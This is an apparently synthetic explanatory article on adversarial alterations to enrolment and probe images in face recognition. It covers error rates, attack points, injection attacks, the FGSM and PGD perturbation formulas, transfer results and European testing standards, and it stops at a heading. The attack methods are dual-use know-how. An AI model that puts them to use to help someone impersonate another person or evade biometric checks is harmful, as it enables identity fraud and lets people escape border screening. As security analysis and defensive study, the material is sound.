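# Adversarial attacks on enrolment and probe images in face recognition, and defences against them

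## How does a face recognition system compare two images, and how are its errors counted?

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of face images to decide whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates to check travellers against their passport photographs, and police forces to search mugshots. Almost every current system relies on a deep neural network, a program whose millions of numerical settings come from training on labelled photographs. Since about 2013, researchers have known that a small, deliberately computed change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, can completely alter such a network's output. An attacker can use these changes, called adversarial alterations, to pass as somebody else or to avoid recognition.

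A face recognition system makes each decision by comparing two images. It stores the enrolment image when a person registers, and later compares it with a new image, called the probe. An attacker may tamper with either image or both. The harm shows up in two error rates that engineers already used to measure ordinary accuracy. The false match rate is the proportion of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as matches, and the false non-match rate is the proportion of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

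### From photograph to decision

Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, divide face recognition into two stages. At enrolment, a camera captures the face and the system links it to the person's credentials. At recognition, the system compares a probe image with what it has stored. Both images go through the same steps, which Grother (2026) lists in order in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

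First, a detector finds the face in the picture. An alignment step then rotates, scales and crops it so that the eyes and mouth fall in roughly the same place every time. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a software library for testing face recognition models under attack, cropped every face to 112 by 112 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each cropped image consists of 37,632 numbers.

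The neural network turns those numbers into an embedding, a much shorter list (512 numbers in many public models). Most systems scale this list so that, as a vector, it has length one. Training moves embeddings of the same person closer together and those of different people further apart, so what matters is an embedding's position relative to others. No single entry represents a feature such as the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes.

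Next comes the comparison score, usually the cosine of the angle θ between the two embeddings. Writing f(x) for the embedding of image x:

s(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁) · f(x₂) = cos θ

Two copies of the same image score 1, and two embeddings at right angles score 0. Some papers, *RobFR* among them, use the squared distance between the embeddings, which carries the same information because both arrows have length one:

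D(x₁, x₂) = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

In the last step, the system declares a match if the score reaches the threshold T. In Grother's account, the system's owner sets T to carry out a policy, which is strict for a bank vault and perhaps looser for a photo album. Many systems also run two checks before the comparison. One rejects poor-quality pictures, and the other looks for signs of an attack, for instance by asking the person to respond to a challenge.

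### The two error rates and the threshold

To measure errors, a tester needs pairs of images with known answers. Mated pairs show the same person twice, and non-mated pairs show two different people. The false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR) are then simple shares:

FMR(T) = (non-mated pairs with s ≥ T) ÷ (all non-mated pairs)

FNMR(T) = (mated pairs with s < T) ÷ (all mated pairs)

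Raising T lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so an FNMR means very little without the FMR measured at the same T.

Testers usually fix the FMR first. They score a large number of non-mated pairs, all from unaltered images, and sort the scores from highest to lowest. With 100,000 pairs and a target of 0.1%, they set the threshold T between the hundredth-highest score and the next one. With T fixed, they then count how many mated pairs score below it. Stricter targets need more pairs, since 100,000 comparisons are too few to measure an FMR of one in a million. However, one photograph each of 10,000 people is enough to form almost 50 million non-mated pairs.

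This procedure also makes scores from different algorithms comparable. Grother reports the scores that several algorithms gave to two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm scored the pair at 6,803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from another company scored it at 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than 5 in 10 million non-mated pairs score that high on either algorithm's scale. A 2014 algorithm scored the pair at 2,521 and failed to match the photographs, because 48% of non-mated pairs score at least that high on its scale.

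*AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023) gives a threshold of cosine 0.36 at an FMR of 0.1% for ArcFace, a widely used public model. That corresponds to an angle of about 69 degrees. Although this angle is wide, strangers seldom fall within it, because unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions tend to lie close to right angles.

Not every paper sets its threshold this way, and the choice affects what counts as a successful attack. For each model, Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the most correct answers on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of news photographs. Their squared-distance threshold for ArcFace is 1.432, equivalent to a cosine of 0.284. If an attack lowered the score for two images of one person to 0.33, the pair would still match at this threshold but not at Deb and colleagues'. The two papers may have used differently trained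 copies of ArcFace, so the comparison is only indicative. Accuracy on LFW is also only a rough measure of security. The standard test has equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs, so a model that classifies 99.5% of them correctly could have an FMR as high as 1%, ten thousand times the one in a million that NIST uses in several of its tests.

A threshold's measured error rates also apply only to the kind of image used to set it. Grother warns that very small faces, 32 by 24 pixels in his example, can produce high similarity scores between different people, and that turning the head to the side raises both error rates at a fixed threshold. Both problems occur without an attacker, because the network receives images unlike those it was built for. The actual FMR then differs from the stated one.

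### One comparison or a search through millions

Verification, often written 1:1, takes one comparison, such as checking a traveller against the photograph in their own passport. Identification, or 1:N, searches an enrolment database by comparing one probe with all N people in it and returning those who score highest.

Grother distinguishes two ways of running a search. In the first, an investigator asks for a fixed number of candidates, such as eight, regardless of their scores, and reviews them by eye. This search always returns candidates, even when the person in the probe is not in the database, so its false alarm rate before human review is 100%. In the second, called "lights out" identification, the system returns only candidates who score above a threshold and acts without human involvement.

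Searches have their own error rates. To obtain the false negative identification rate (FNIR), NIST runs probes of people who are in the database and counts the searches in which the right person does not appear at or above the threshold. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people outside the database that return at least one candidate anyway. If the N comparisons were independent, and each had the same FMR, the two kinds of false positive would be related by

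FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

With 12 million people enrolled and an FMR of one in a million, the expected number of false matches per search is 12, and practically every search produces at least one. Holding the FPIR to 0.1% would require an FMR of about 1 in 12 billion. The formula gives only an order of magnitude, because real comparisons are not independent and some search algorithms adjust their scores to the size of the database. It still shows why a threshold that works well at a passport gate is useless for a national search. In 2021, Jain and colleagues put the best FNIR for a database of 12 million at 5.8%, with the FPIR at 0.1%. Algorithms have improved since then.

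Yang and colleagues chose to test verification because its protocol is well defined and its results are also a useful guide to identification. FMR and FNMR are therefore the natural rates for measuring an attack's effect.

### Alterations that push a score across the threshold

An adversarial alteration is a change to an image that an attacker computes in order to move the comparison score to the wrong side of T. In a dodging attack the two images show the same person and the attacker wants the score below T, which raises the FNMR. In an impersonation attack they show different people and the attacker wants it at or above T, which raises the FMR. Yang and colleagues write both as optimisation problems. Given an image x to alter and a reference image r of the person to be avoided or imitated, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that solves

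dodging: maximise D(x′, r), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

impersonation: minimise D(x′, r), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. The most common measure of that change, the ℓ∞ norm, caps the change to each colour value separately. With ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, no value may move by more than 8. The ℓ2 norm caps the combined size of all the changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change. Under either norm, the budget is an imperfect proxy for the requirement that a person should not notice the change.

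A white-box attacker knows the recognition model completely, including its parameters, and can use them to calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge, but may develop the alteration on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target, or send the target many images and learn from its scores or decisions.

Terms vary between papers. Deb and colleagues call dodging "obfuscation". Grother uses "evasion" and "spoofing" for the two aims when the attacker acts in front of the camera, for example by wearing a mask, instead of editing a file.

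Deb and colleagues illustrate dodging on ArcFace with white-box alterations of a single photograph. A one-step method lowered the score to 0.27, and a many-step method lowered it to 0.12 but changed the photograph more visibly. Both scores are below the threshold of 0.36. The drops are large, because each altered photograph was compared with its own original, and the pair would have scored exactly 1 without the alteration. These are single examples, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

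### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a tester has 100,000 non-mated pairs and 1,000 mated pairs, all unaltered, and sets the threshold so that 100 of the non-mated pairs reach it. The FMR is 100 ÷ 100,000, or 0.1%. At that threshold 20 of the mated pairs fall short, so the FNMR is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%. (With only 20 failures the estimate is loose. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.2% to 3.1%.)

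An attacker now alters one image in each of the 1,000 mated pairs to dodge. The tester counts again at the same threshold. This time 700 pairs score below it, so the FNMR under attack is 70%. The FMR is still 0.1%, because neither the non-mated pairs nor the threshold has changed. An operator who monitored only the FMR would therefore not detect the attack.

Impersonation raises the FMR instead. If an attacker altered one image in each of 1,000 non-mated pairs and 400 of those pairs then reached the threshold, the FMR under attack would be 40%, while the FNMR on unaltered mated pairs would stay at 2%. All these numbers are made up, and the 70% and 40% would change with the budget, the attacker's knowledge and the model. Changing the model, for example by retraining it to resist attacks, also requires a new threshold.

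Error rates under attack are calculated only from attempts in which an attack takes place. If one traveller in 10,000 uses a dodging attack that succeeds 70% of the time, the overall failure rate at a border gate rises by less than 0.01 percentage points, but the gate will probably fail to recognise a wanted traveller who uses the attack.

### What "FMR under attack" has to do with the standard rates

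The phrase "FMR under attack" stretches a standard term. Grother defines FMR using "impostor comparisons", but in ordinary accuracy testing these involve "zero-effort impostors", people who make no attempt to deceive the system. Testers simply compare their normal photographs with the records of others. An FMR of one in a million therefore describes how often strangers resemble each other by accident, and a determined attacker would not necessarily need a million attempts.

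On a given set of images, the ordinary FMR depends on the model and the threshold. The FMR under attack also depends on the attack method, the budget, the attacker's knowledge and the choice of victim, so a figure quoted without those conditions cannot be compared with others. The term "FMR under attack" is still useful because both rates count the same error, over the same kind of pair and at the same threshold, so comparing them shows how far the attack has moved the rate.

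Most papers on adversarial attacks report an attack success rate instead. Yang and colleagues define it as the share of attacked pairs on which the system's answer is wrong. This equals the FNMR under attack for mated pairs and the FMR under attack for non-mated pairs. The definition includes pairs the system got wrong before the attack, so the dodging attack in the invented example has a success rate of 70%. Counting only the 980 pairs that matched before the attack would give 680 ÷ 980, or 69.4%, assuming the 20 original failures stayed failures. The difference is small here but grows when the system makes more errors before the attack.

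A single success rate also applies to only one budget, so Yang and colleagues add two other measures. They use a binary search on ε to find the smallest alteration that succeeds for each pair, and report the median size. They also plot the success rate against ε. This curve is more informative, because two models with similar success rates at one budget may have very different rates at half that budget.

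The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) comes from testing defences against masks, printed photographs and replayed videos. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard in that field, defines it as the share of impostor attacks with one kind of attack instrument that the complete system accepts. It differs from the FMR under attack in two ways. It covers only attacks presented to the camera, so it excludes files altered after capture or inside the enrolment database. It also counts an attack as accepted only if the attack reaches the threshold and passes every other check, including any attack detector. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker presents a printed mask 1,000 times, the detector stops 900 attempts, and 60 of the other 100 match the victim. The IAPAR is 6%, while the match rate among the images that reached the comparison step is 60%. The two rates are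 equal if the system has no other checks and the attacker works only in front of the camera.

### How accurate are leading systems when nobody attacks them?

NIST runs the best-known independent test, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). It runs developers' submitted algorithms as black boxes on images that the developers never see. The one-to-one part of the test measures accuracy on several kinds of photograph, but not resistance to adversarial alterations. Grother lists "the image is not manipulated" as one of the conditions for successful face search.

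The false non-match rates below are the lowest after NIST's updates of 6 October and 6 November 2026, as reported by the trade publication Biometric Update in *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*.

| Images compared | FMR at the threshold | Lowest FNMR reported |
|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% |
| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% |
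| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% |
| Self-service kiosk photograph and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.72% |

Error rates vary much more between rows than between the leading developers. On mugshots, four developers tie at 0.20% and twelve more are at 0.21%. The error rate for kiosk photographs, in which travellers may not be facing the camera, is about 27 times the rate for visa photographs.

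The first two rows are more reliable than the last two. An earlier article, Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026), covered NIST's report of 1 September and gave the same best figures for mugshots and visa photographs. But it gave a best figure of 0.16% for two border photographs, and for kiosks it listed one algorithm at 0.53% and the others between 3.7% and 4%. The later article omits both results without explanation. The 0.53% kiosk result is about seven times better than any other algorithm's and deserves some suspicion until someone explains it.

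Typical algorithms also make considerably more errors than the leading ones. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports an FNMR of 1.08% on border photographs, at the same FMR of one in a million, for an algorithm that ranked 112th among more than 350. That is nearly four times the 0.28% in the table, and more than half of the algorithms did worse. Academics run most of their attacks on public research models, which are different from the algorithms in NIST's ranking, so it would be a mistake to compare a success rate from a paper on ArcFace directly with NIST's best figures.

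The false match rate (FMR) is also an average, and it hides large differences between groups of people. Grother reports results for one commercial algorithm, tested on men aged 20 to 35 at a fixed threshold with a nominal FMR of 3 in 100,000. The rate was as low as about 1 in 24,000 for pairs of men from eastern Europe, but reached about 1 in 1,600 for pairs from West Africa and pairs from south-east Asia. Between men from distant regions, it was often around 1 in a million or less. An attacker who can choose whom to impersonate will presumably choose someone of the same sex and of similar age and origin. High scores are more common for such pairs than the nominal rate suggests, even when the images are unaltered.

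## Who can alter an enrolment image or a probe?

An attacker can alter only the images they have access to. A passport applicant may be able to hand in a retouched photograph but has no access to the camera at the border gate. Someone who opens a bank account on their phone controls the camera but not the bank's servers. The attacker's access determines which attacks are realistic and whether they need a subtle alteration.

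### Points of attack on a biometric system

Security researchers often mark the places where an attacker could interfere on a diagram of the system. *AdvFaces* (Deb, Zhang and Jain, 2019) reproduces an older diagram by Ratha and colleagues with eight such points, and places altered face images at two of them. At point 2, the altered image replaces the genuine picture as input to the neural network. At point 6, it enters the gallery, the collection of enrolment images.

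ISO/IEC 30107-1 lists nine points where a biometric system can be attacked, which Carta (2025) labels in the slides *Injection attack*. Two involve the incoming image, which can be attacked in front of the camera (a presentation attack) or after it (an injection attack). Two more involve stored data, where an attacker may modify the database or an individual reference. At the other five, the attacker interferes with the signal processor, the data it extracts, the comparator, the score or the decision. An attacker who can overwrite the score or the decision does not need an altered face.

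Point 6 in *AdvFaces* covers both an intruder who breaks into the database and an applicant who submits a prepared photograph in the normal way. One altered image at this point affects only comparisons with its own record, so Deb and colleagues' suggestion that it could compromise the entire gallery seems too strong. The success rates in the paper come from altered probes.

### Routes to the enrolment image

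Some countries let people bring their own photograph when they apply for a passport or identity card, according to TS 119 461, a 2025 standard on identity checks from the European standards body ETSI. ETSI is concerned about morphs, which blend the faces of two or more people, but an applicant could alter the photograph in other ways too.

ETSI requires services that read a passport chip to validate the issuer's digital signature. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the photograph since the authority issued the passport, but a photograph that the applicant altered beforehand also passes this check.

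Remote registration gives the applicant more control. *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding* (2025), a joint paper by the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, describes the usual process, in which the applicant films their face and their identity document and the service compares the two. The document photograph acts as the enrolment image, and a frame from the face video acts as the probe. The service reads the photograph from the document's chip where possible, but some countries restrict this by law, and the service must then use the printed photograph.

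ETSI requires the applicant to show a physical document live on video and does not consider a still photograph sufficient. The service must verify at least three security features, two of which must change appearance with the viewing angle, as a hologram does. Even so, ANSSI and BSI warn that video cannot adequately test many features designed for inspection by hand, such as raised printing and ultraviolet marks.

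An operator may also build its enrolment database from photographs on the web. People who post pictures of themselves can alter them first with privacy tools, so here the "attacker" may be someone who does not want strangers to identify them. They have no control over unaltered photographs the operator already holds.

Finally, an insider or intruder may gain write access to the database. Such an attacker has the most power and the least need for subtlety.

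### Routes to the probe

An attacker in front of the camera can hold up a photograph or screen, wear a mask, or change their own appearance with make-up or patterned glasses. They cannot set individual pixels, because the lighting, the viewing angle and the camera affect the image. Deb and colleagues note that masks and replayed videos may be conspicuous where staff are watching, such as at an airport.

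An injection attack doesn't require the attacker to alter the physical scene. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a technical specification from the European Committee for Standardization, defines it as replacing the sample from the capture device with another before feature extraction. Carta, who edited the specification, divides the methods into two groups. The attacker either substitutes a false camera that the system accepts as real, or leaves the real camera running and replaces its images before they reach the rest of the system.

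Carta gives two reasons to inject a video instead of holding a screen up to the camera. The best liveness detectors, which check for a live person, now easily recognise screens, and an injected image loses little or no quality. Image quality is especially important for adversarial alterations, because a change of a few brightness levels per pixel might not survive display on a screen and recapture by a camera. Injection delivers the change almost intact, although the system's own compression and resizing may still weaken it.

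ETSI's rules allow the applicant's own device to capture the image, but require the comparison, storage and decision to take place in an environment that the service controls. This closes off most later points of attack but leaves the phone or computer exposed.

Injection is also easier to repeat. Biometric Update's *EAB preview biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider presentation attacks mostly manual and small in scale, whereas an attacker who has found a way to inject data can reuse it in volume. Figures for how often injection attacks happen are less reliable. Carta quotes a 783% rise in 2024 reported by iProov, which sells protection against such attacks, but does not give the number of attacks behind the percentage.

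### What the attacker wants and knows

The attacker's goal is either dodging or impersonation, but the attacker does not have to be the person in the picture. Someone could tamper with another person's enrolment image to lock that person out of their account. This affects the false non-match rate (FNMR) in the same way as a dodging attack, but the person who fails to match is the victim, not the attacker.

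Deb and colleagues use the term "semi-whitebox" for a black-box attack in which the attacker trains an image generator on a substitute model. They consider white-box access unrealistic, because attackers may be unable to obtain a deployed model. One query-based method they cite needs at least 1,000 queries to produce a realistic altered face, but most commercial systems permit only a few at a time. White-box access is more realistic where an operator uses a model that anyone can download.

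The attacker may also lack the other image in the comparison. *AdvFaces* does not need the stored enrolment image. For dodging, its generator learns to lower the score between the altered image and the original. For impersonation, it learns to raise the score between the altered image and another image of the target. An earlier method by Song and colleagues needed at least five images of the target.

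A rough calculation shows what working with a stand-in photograph costs. Suppose that the stand-in and the real image score c against each other, and that the altered image scores ŝ against the stand-in. If nothing else links the altered image to the real one, then

s ≈ c × ŝ

As a hypothetical example, suppose c is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.36. An impersonator who scores 0.45 against the stand-in would score only about 0.32 against the real image and fail; they would need about 0.51 against the stand-in to succeed. A dodger who scores 0.30 against the stand-in would score about 0.21 against the real image and still succeed. Not knowing the other image therefore tends to hurt impersonators more than dodgers. The estimate probably makes dodging look easier than it is, since an altered picture may keep some resemblance to other photographs of the same person.

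An attacker who alters an enrolment image usually has to accept this uncertainty, because the probe does not exist yet. The person may be older by then, under different lighting and in front of a different camera. The attacker can prepare by collecting several photographs p₁, …, pₖ of the person who will later stand in front of the camera, and choosing the altered enrolment image e′ to lower or raise the average score:

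dodging: minimise (1/k) Σ s(e′, pᵢ), subject to ‖e′ − e‖ ≤ ε

impersonation: maximise (1/k) Σ s(e′, pᵢ), subject to ‖e′ − e‖ ≤ ε

The operator may also replace its recognition model and recompute every embedding from the stored pictures. The alteration must then work on a model that the attacker could not have tested. However, the attacker has plenty of time to prepare, and a single successful alteration affects every later comparison with that record.

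### When a subtle alteration is unnecessary

Someone who fully controls the database can store their own photograph under another person's name. The system will then identify them as that person without any adversarial alteration, because the network is correctly matching two images of the same face. They could also delete a record or replace its photograph with a stranger's.

The same applies to many attacks on the probe. A fraudster who wants to pass as a particular victim, and can inject video into an unsupervised check, can use a recording or deepfake of the victim. The video has to look like the victim and get past the attack detectors, but it doesn't have to look like the fraudster as well.

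A perturbation is useful when an image must pass a check as one person while the network matches it to someone else or to no enrolled person. A passport officer may compare the photograph with the applicant, a border guard may notice a mask, and a reviewer may look through registration photographs for faces that do not fit their names. Automated checks for image quality or duplicate records can have a similar effect. The perturbation budget ε is a proxy for these checks, so a success rate at ε = 8 matters most where a person or another program inspects the image.

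### Four cases

Each comparison falls into one of four cases, depending on which images the attacker has altered.

| Case | Realistic example | Main constraint on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither image altered | An ordinary traveller at a passport gate | None; this gives the standard FMR and FNMR |
| Probe only | A wanted person wears patterned glasses at a staffed gate | The enrolment image is out of reach and perhaps unknown |
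| Enrolment only | A passport applicant supplies an altered photograph so that an accomplice can use the passport | The alteration must work on future probes |
| Both images altered | An applicant for a remote identity service sends altered video of both their document and their face | Both videos must pass the service's checks |

Deb and colleagues give an example of altering only the enrolment image. A terrorist on a US border watchlist enrols an altered picture so that their unaltered face later matches a harmless identity at the border. This is plausible if the system compares the traveller only with the altered picture. But if the watchlist also holds an unaltered photograph of the terrorist, the system will compare the traveller's face with that too, and the attack does not lower the resulting match score.

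The last case depends heavily on how the service obtains the document photograph. Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*, which covers a talk by Chris Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium, describes injection into both the probe and the document submission. If the service reads a signed chip, the applicant can't change the document photograph without invalidating the signature, so they can alter only the probe, unless an altered photograph got into the document when the authority issued it. An attacker may also be able to affect both the stored template and the probe if the system updates the template after each successful match.

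### How do laboratories test injection attacks?

CEN published CEN/TS 18099, its specification for testing resistance to injection attacks, in November 2024. In 2026, Biometric Update described it as the only formal specification in operation for this purpose. It does not cover attacks presented to the camera or tampering with the database.

According to Carta, a laboratory looks for an attack that gets past the system, tries to reproduce it, and then rates its difficulty. The rating depends on the time, expertise and equipment involved, and on the attacker's knowledge of the product and access to biometric characteristics. The laboratory can test a product at a basic, substantial or high level.

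A 2025 draft of the planned international standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, requires the laboratory to select at least ten attack types at the substantial and high levels, though the text may have changed since. Each type combines an injection method with a class of injected material. A single successful attack is enough to identify a vulnerability, and repeating it once shows that an attacker can exploit it. Attacks rated as harder than the test level do not count against the product. The laboratory also tests the product with genuine users, and the draft gives an error rate above 15% as an example of a failing result.

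Such a test measures the FMR under attack only imprecisely. If a particular attack works 5% of the time and a laboratory tries it 20 times, the laboratory has about a 36% chance of seeing no successes. The result also depends on which attacks the laboratory chooses. The draft's definition of a modified sample is broad enough to include adversarial alterations, but its examples for faces are recorded videos, deepfakes and AI-generated images. A laboratory could apparently fill its list of ten without trying a perturbation computed against the recognition network.

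Commercial testing of injection attack detection has begun. A sponsored article, Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), announced that the laboratory iBeta was offering tests up to the high level and said the international standard was planned for publication in 2027. Earlier in 2026, Allgrove estimated that the standard would take almost two more years. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* page lists it as a working draft whose comment period has closed.

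### What do European rules require?

ETSI's standard gives remote services until the end of 2026 to have an accredited laboratory test their injection detection. This applies to services that claim to meet the standard and check applicants against an identity document. Services at ETSI's "Baseline" level of identity proofing need the substantial test, and those at its "Extended" level need the high one. They must repeat the test at least every two years. The end-of-2026 deadline also applies to laboratory evaluation of presentation attack detection.

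ETSI sets no numerical limit for false matches. Each service must state its own goals, at least as strict as industry best practice, and test its face recognition against them. Services must detect injection of a false face video ("shall"), but ETSI only recommends that they check the photograph in a genuine document for morphs ("should").

From 19 August 2027, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) will make the standard the legal reference for verifying people who receive qualified certificates or qualified electronic attestations, which are regulated digital credentials. The regulation does not cover police searches or ordinary passport gates.

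Testing of the document video is less developed than testing of the face video. In July 2025, ANSSI and BSI found no standard for testing how well remote services check documents, and called for common criteria. The European Commission has since required an accredited laboratory or national authority to test several of a service's document checks by 19 August 2027, including its protection against injected video and its detection of manipulated documents. The tests must be repeated every two years. These checks protect the enrolment image during remote registration, but they cannot detect changes an applicant made to the photograph before a passport office accepted it.

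## What does altering the probe do to the error rates?

An altered probe can raise either error rate far above its normal value. The increase depends mainly on what the attacker knows and where the operator has set the threshold. White-box dodging has succeeded in more than 99% of comparisons. Against unknown models, success rates in published tests range from about 1% to more than 90%.

### How does an attacker calculate the change?

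The attacker first chooses a quantity L to increase. If x is the probe, r the enrolment image and s their comparison score, then

dodging: L(x) = −s(x, r)

impersonation: L(x) = s(x, r)

An attacker with full access to the network can calculate the gradient of L, written ∇L. It has one entry for each colour value in the image, equal to the rate at which L changes as that value rises. Developers use the same kind of calculation to train networks, so standard software does it in a fraction of a second.

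The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It moves every colour value by the full perturbation budget ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇L(x)))

The clip operation keeps each value within the valid image range. Using only the gradient's sign makes sense under an ℓ∞ budget because, for small changes, each value contributes its change multiplied by its gradient entry, so the attacker gains most by moving every value as far as the budget allows.

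Tiny changes to individual colour values can add up to a large change in the score. A face crop of 160 by 160 pixels has 76,800 colour values. As an invented example, suppose that changing any one of them by one brightness level shifts the score by five millionths. If the attacker changes all of them by one level, each in whichever direction helps the attack, the score shifts by about 0.38. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift it by little more than 0.001, because the individual shifts mostly cancel out.

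This arithmetic treats the network as a straight line, which it is not. After a large step the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The projection Π brings the image back into the budget. If a colour value started at 100 and ε is 8, and a step takes it to 109, the projection reduces it to 108. It leaves values within the limits unchanged.

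If a dodger's only photograph of themselves is the probe, the attack starts by comparing that image with itself. The score is then at its maximum of 1, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction in which to change the image. Adding a little random noise before the first step solves this.

### A white-box test that alters only the probe

In a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, Mahmoudifar (2026) ran both methods on a public recognition network. Each test altered only the first image of a pair and used the second as the enrolment image. The attacker had the second image and complete knowledge of the network.

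The thesis used 200 mated and 200 non-mated pairs, all classified correctly by the system before the attack. The threshold was a cosine of 0.227, where the two error rates were about equal on a separate set of pairs. The largest budget was 0.010 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 1.3 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255. That is much smaller than the ε = 8 common in other papers.

Altering the probe substantially raised both the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR). PGD raised them more than FGSM did, as theory predicts. Impersonation succeeded more often than dodging, so at this threshold the attack raised the FMR more than the FNMR.

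Several features of the design limit these findings. With 200 pairs of each kind, sampling error alone can move a success rate by up to seven percentage points. Mahmoudifar took the test faces from VGGFace2, which the network's developers had used to train it, so the network may have seen some of these people before. The attack also changed the cropped face directly, which assumes that detection and alignment would leave the alteration intact. PGD may also have been weaker than necessary. It took seven steps of ε/7, which can never add up to more than ε if the attack starts from the unaltered image. The projection then has no effect, and a pixel value that moves the wrong way early on can no longer reach the edge of the budget. Larger steps would avoid this.

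### Why do attacks made on one model often work on another?

An attacker who works on a substitute model depends on transferability. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) defines this as an altered image's ability to affect models other than those used to make it.

Transfer is possible even between rather different models, as a simple approximation shows. If the gradients of the two models have the same sign at a share p of the colour values, and all gradient entries are about equally large, a step computed on the substitute has 2p − 1 times the effect on the target that a white-box step would have. The attacker therefore keeps 20% of the effect when the signs agree at 60% of the values, and none when they agree at only half.

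Some agreement between face models is likely, because developers train most of them for the same task, often on overlapping collections of photographs. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that well-trained face models are almost isometries of one another. This means that if two faces are close together in one model's embedding space, they are about equally close in another's, although the individual numbers in the embeddings differ. An image that moves towards a victim in one space will therefore tend to do so in the other.

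However, this finding concerns ordinary face images. A pattern of faint noise may depend on a peculiarity of the substitute that the target does not share. Attacks therefore transfer much less reliably than the similarity of the two spaces suggests, and the published rates vary widely.

### AdvFaces and the difference between 97% and 24%

The early transfer results in *AdvFaces* (Deb et al., 2019) are often misread. The paper's abstract reports success rates "as high as" 97.22% for dodging and 24.30% for impersonation.

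The method trains a generator, a network that takes a photograph and outputs a faint mask to add to it. The generator is trained to move the score in the desired direction on FaceNet, a public recognition model, while keeping the mask small and making the altered photographs hard for a second network to distinguish from real ones. Once trained, it takes about a hundredth of a second per photograph and needs no further access to any recognition model. It puts most of the change around the eyebrows, eyes and nose.

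Deb and colleagues tested the altered images on FaceNet and on four models that were not used in the training, two of them commercial. For comparison, they also used PGD to generate images against FaceNet and tested those on the other four models.

| Model tested | Attacker's knowledge | Dodging, AdvFaces | Dodging, PGD | Impersonation, AdvFaces | Impersonation, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | White-box | 99.67% | 99.70% | 20.85% | 76.79% |
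| SphereFace | Black-box | 97.22% | 99.34% | 20.19% | 9.03% |
| ArcFace | Black-box | 64.53% | 33.25% | 24.30% | 19.50% |
| Commercial product A | Black-box | 82.98% | 18.74% | 20.75% | 1.76% |
| Commercial product B | Black-box | 60.71% | 1.49% | 19.85% | 12.49% |

The headline dodging figure comes from SphereFace, and the headline impersonation figure comes from ArcFace. On ArcFace, at a threshold of 0.28 and a nominal FMR of 0.1%, the FNMR under attack was 64.53% and the FMR under attack was 24.30%, which is 243 times the nominal rate.

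PGD dodging almost always worked on FaceNet and almost never on the second commercial product, so a white-box success rate can be a very poor predictor of a black-box one. Comparing PGD with AdvFaces is less straightforward. PGD transferred badly even though it changed the photographs far more. Its dodging images averaged 0.29 on a similarity scale where identical images score 1, while those from AdvFaces averaged 0.95. However, PGD's dodging version also steered each face towards a randomly chosen other person, which is harder than moving it away from the enrolled one.

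These results are seven years old, and the models are older, but the results are still useful evidence of how much the success rate depends on the target.

### Why is dodging usually easier at a strict threshold?

The Turku thesis found impersonation easier, while *AdvFaces* found dodging easier by a wide margin. The distance to the threshold partly explains the difference. Suppose a mated pair scores 0.65 and a non-mated pair scores 0.05, which are invented but plausible values. At the thesis's threshold of 0.227, the dodger must lower the score by 0.42 and the impersonator must raise it by 0.18. At a threshold of 0.54, about where some current models reach an FMR of one in a million, the dodger needs a drop of 0.11 and the impersonator a rise of 0.49.

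Direction matters as well. An impersonator must move the probe's embedding towards one particular point. A dodger can move it almost anywhere else. Suppose that an alteration turns the embedding by an angle φ in a random direction. The same rule as for a stand-in photograph then gives a new score of roughly

s′ ≈ s × cos φ

Rotating the embedding by 60 degrees would lower the mated score from 0.65 to about 0.33, below a strict threshold, but would leave the stranger's score close to zero. An attack that transfers poorly moves the embedding partly in the wrong direction, but it can still succeed at dodging.

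Deb and colleagues' impersonator also had to work from a different photograph of the target than the one used in the comparison. The attacker in the thesis had the comparison image itself, had access to the network and faced a lenient threshold, and so avoided most of an impersonator's usual handicaps. The two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of each handicap, but their results do not contradict each other.

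### Interference with the camera

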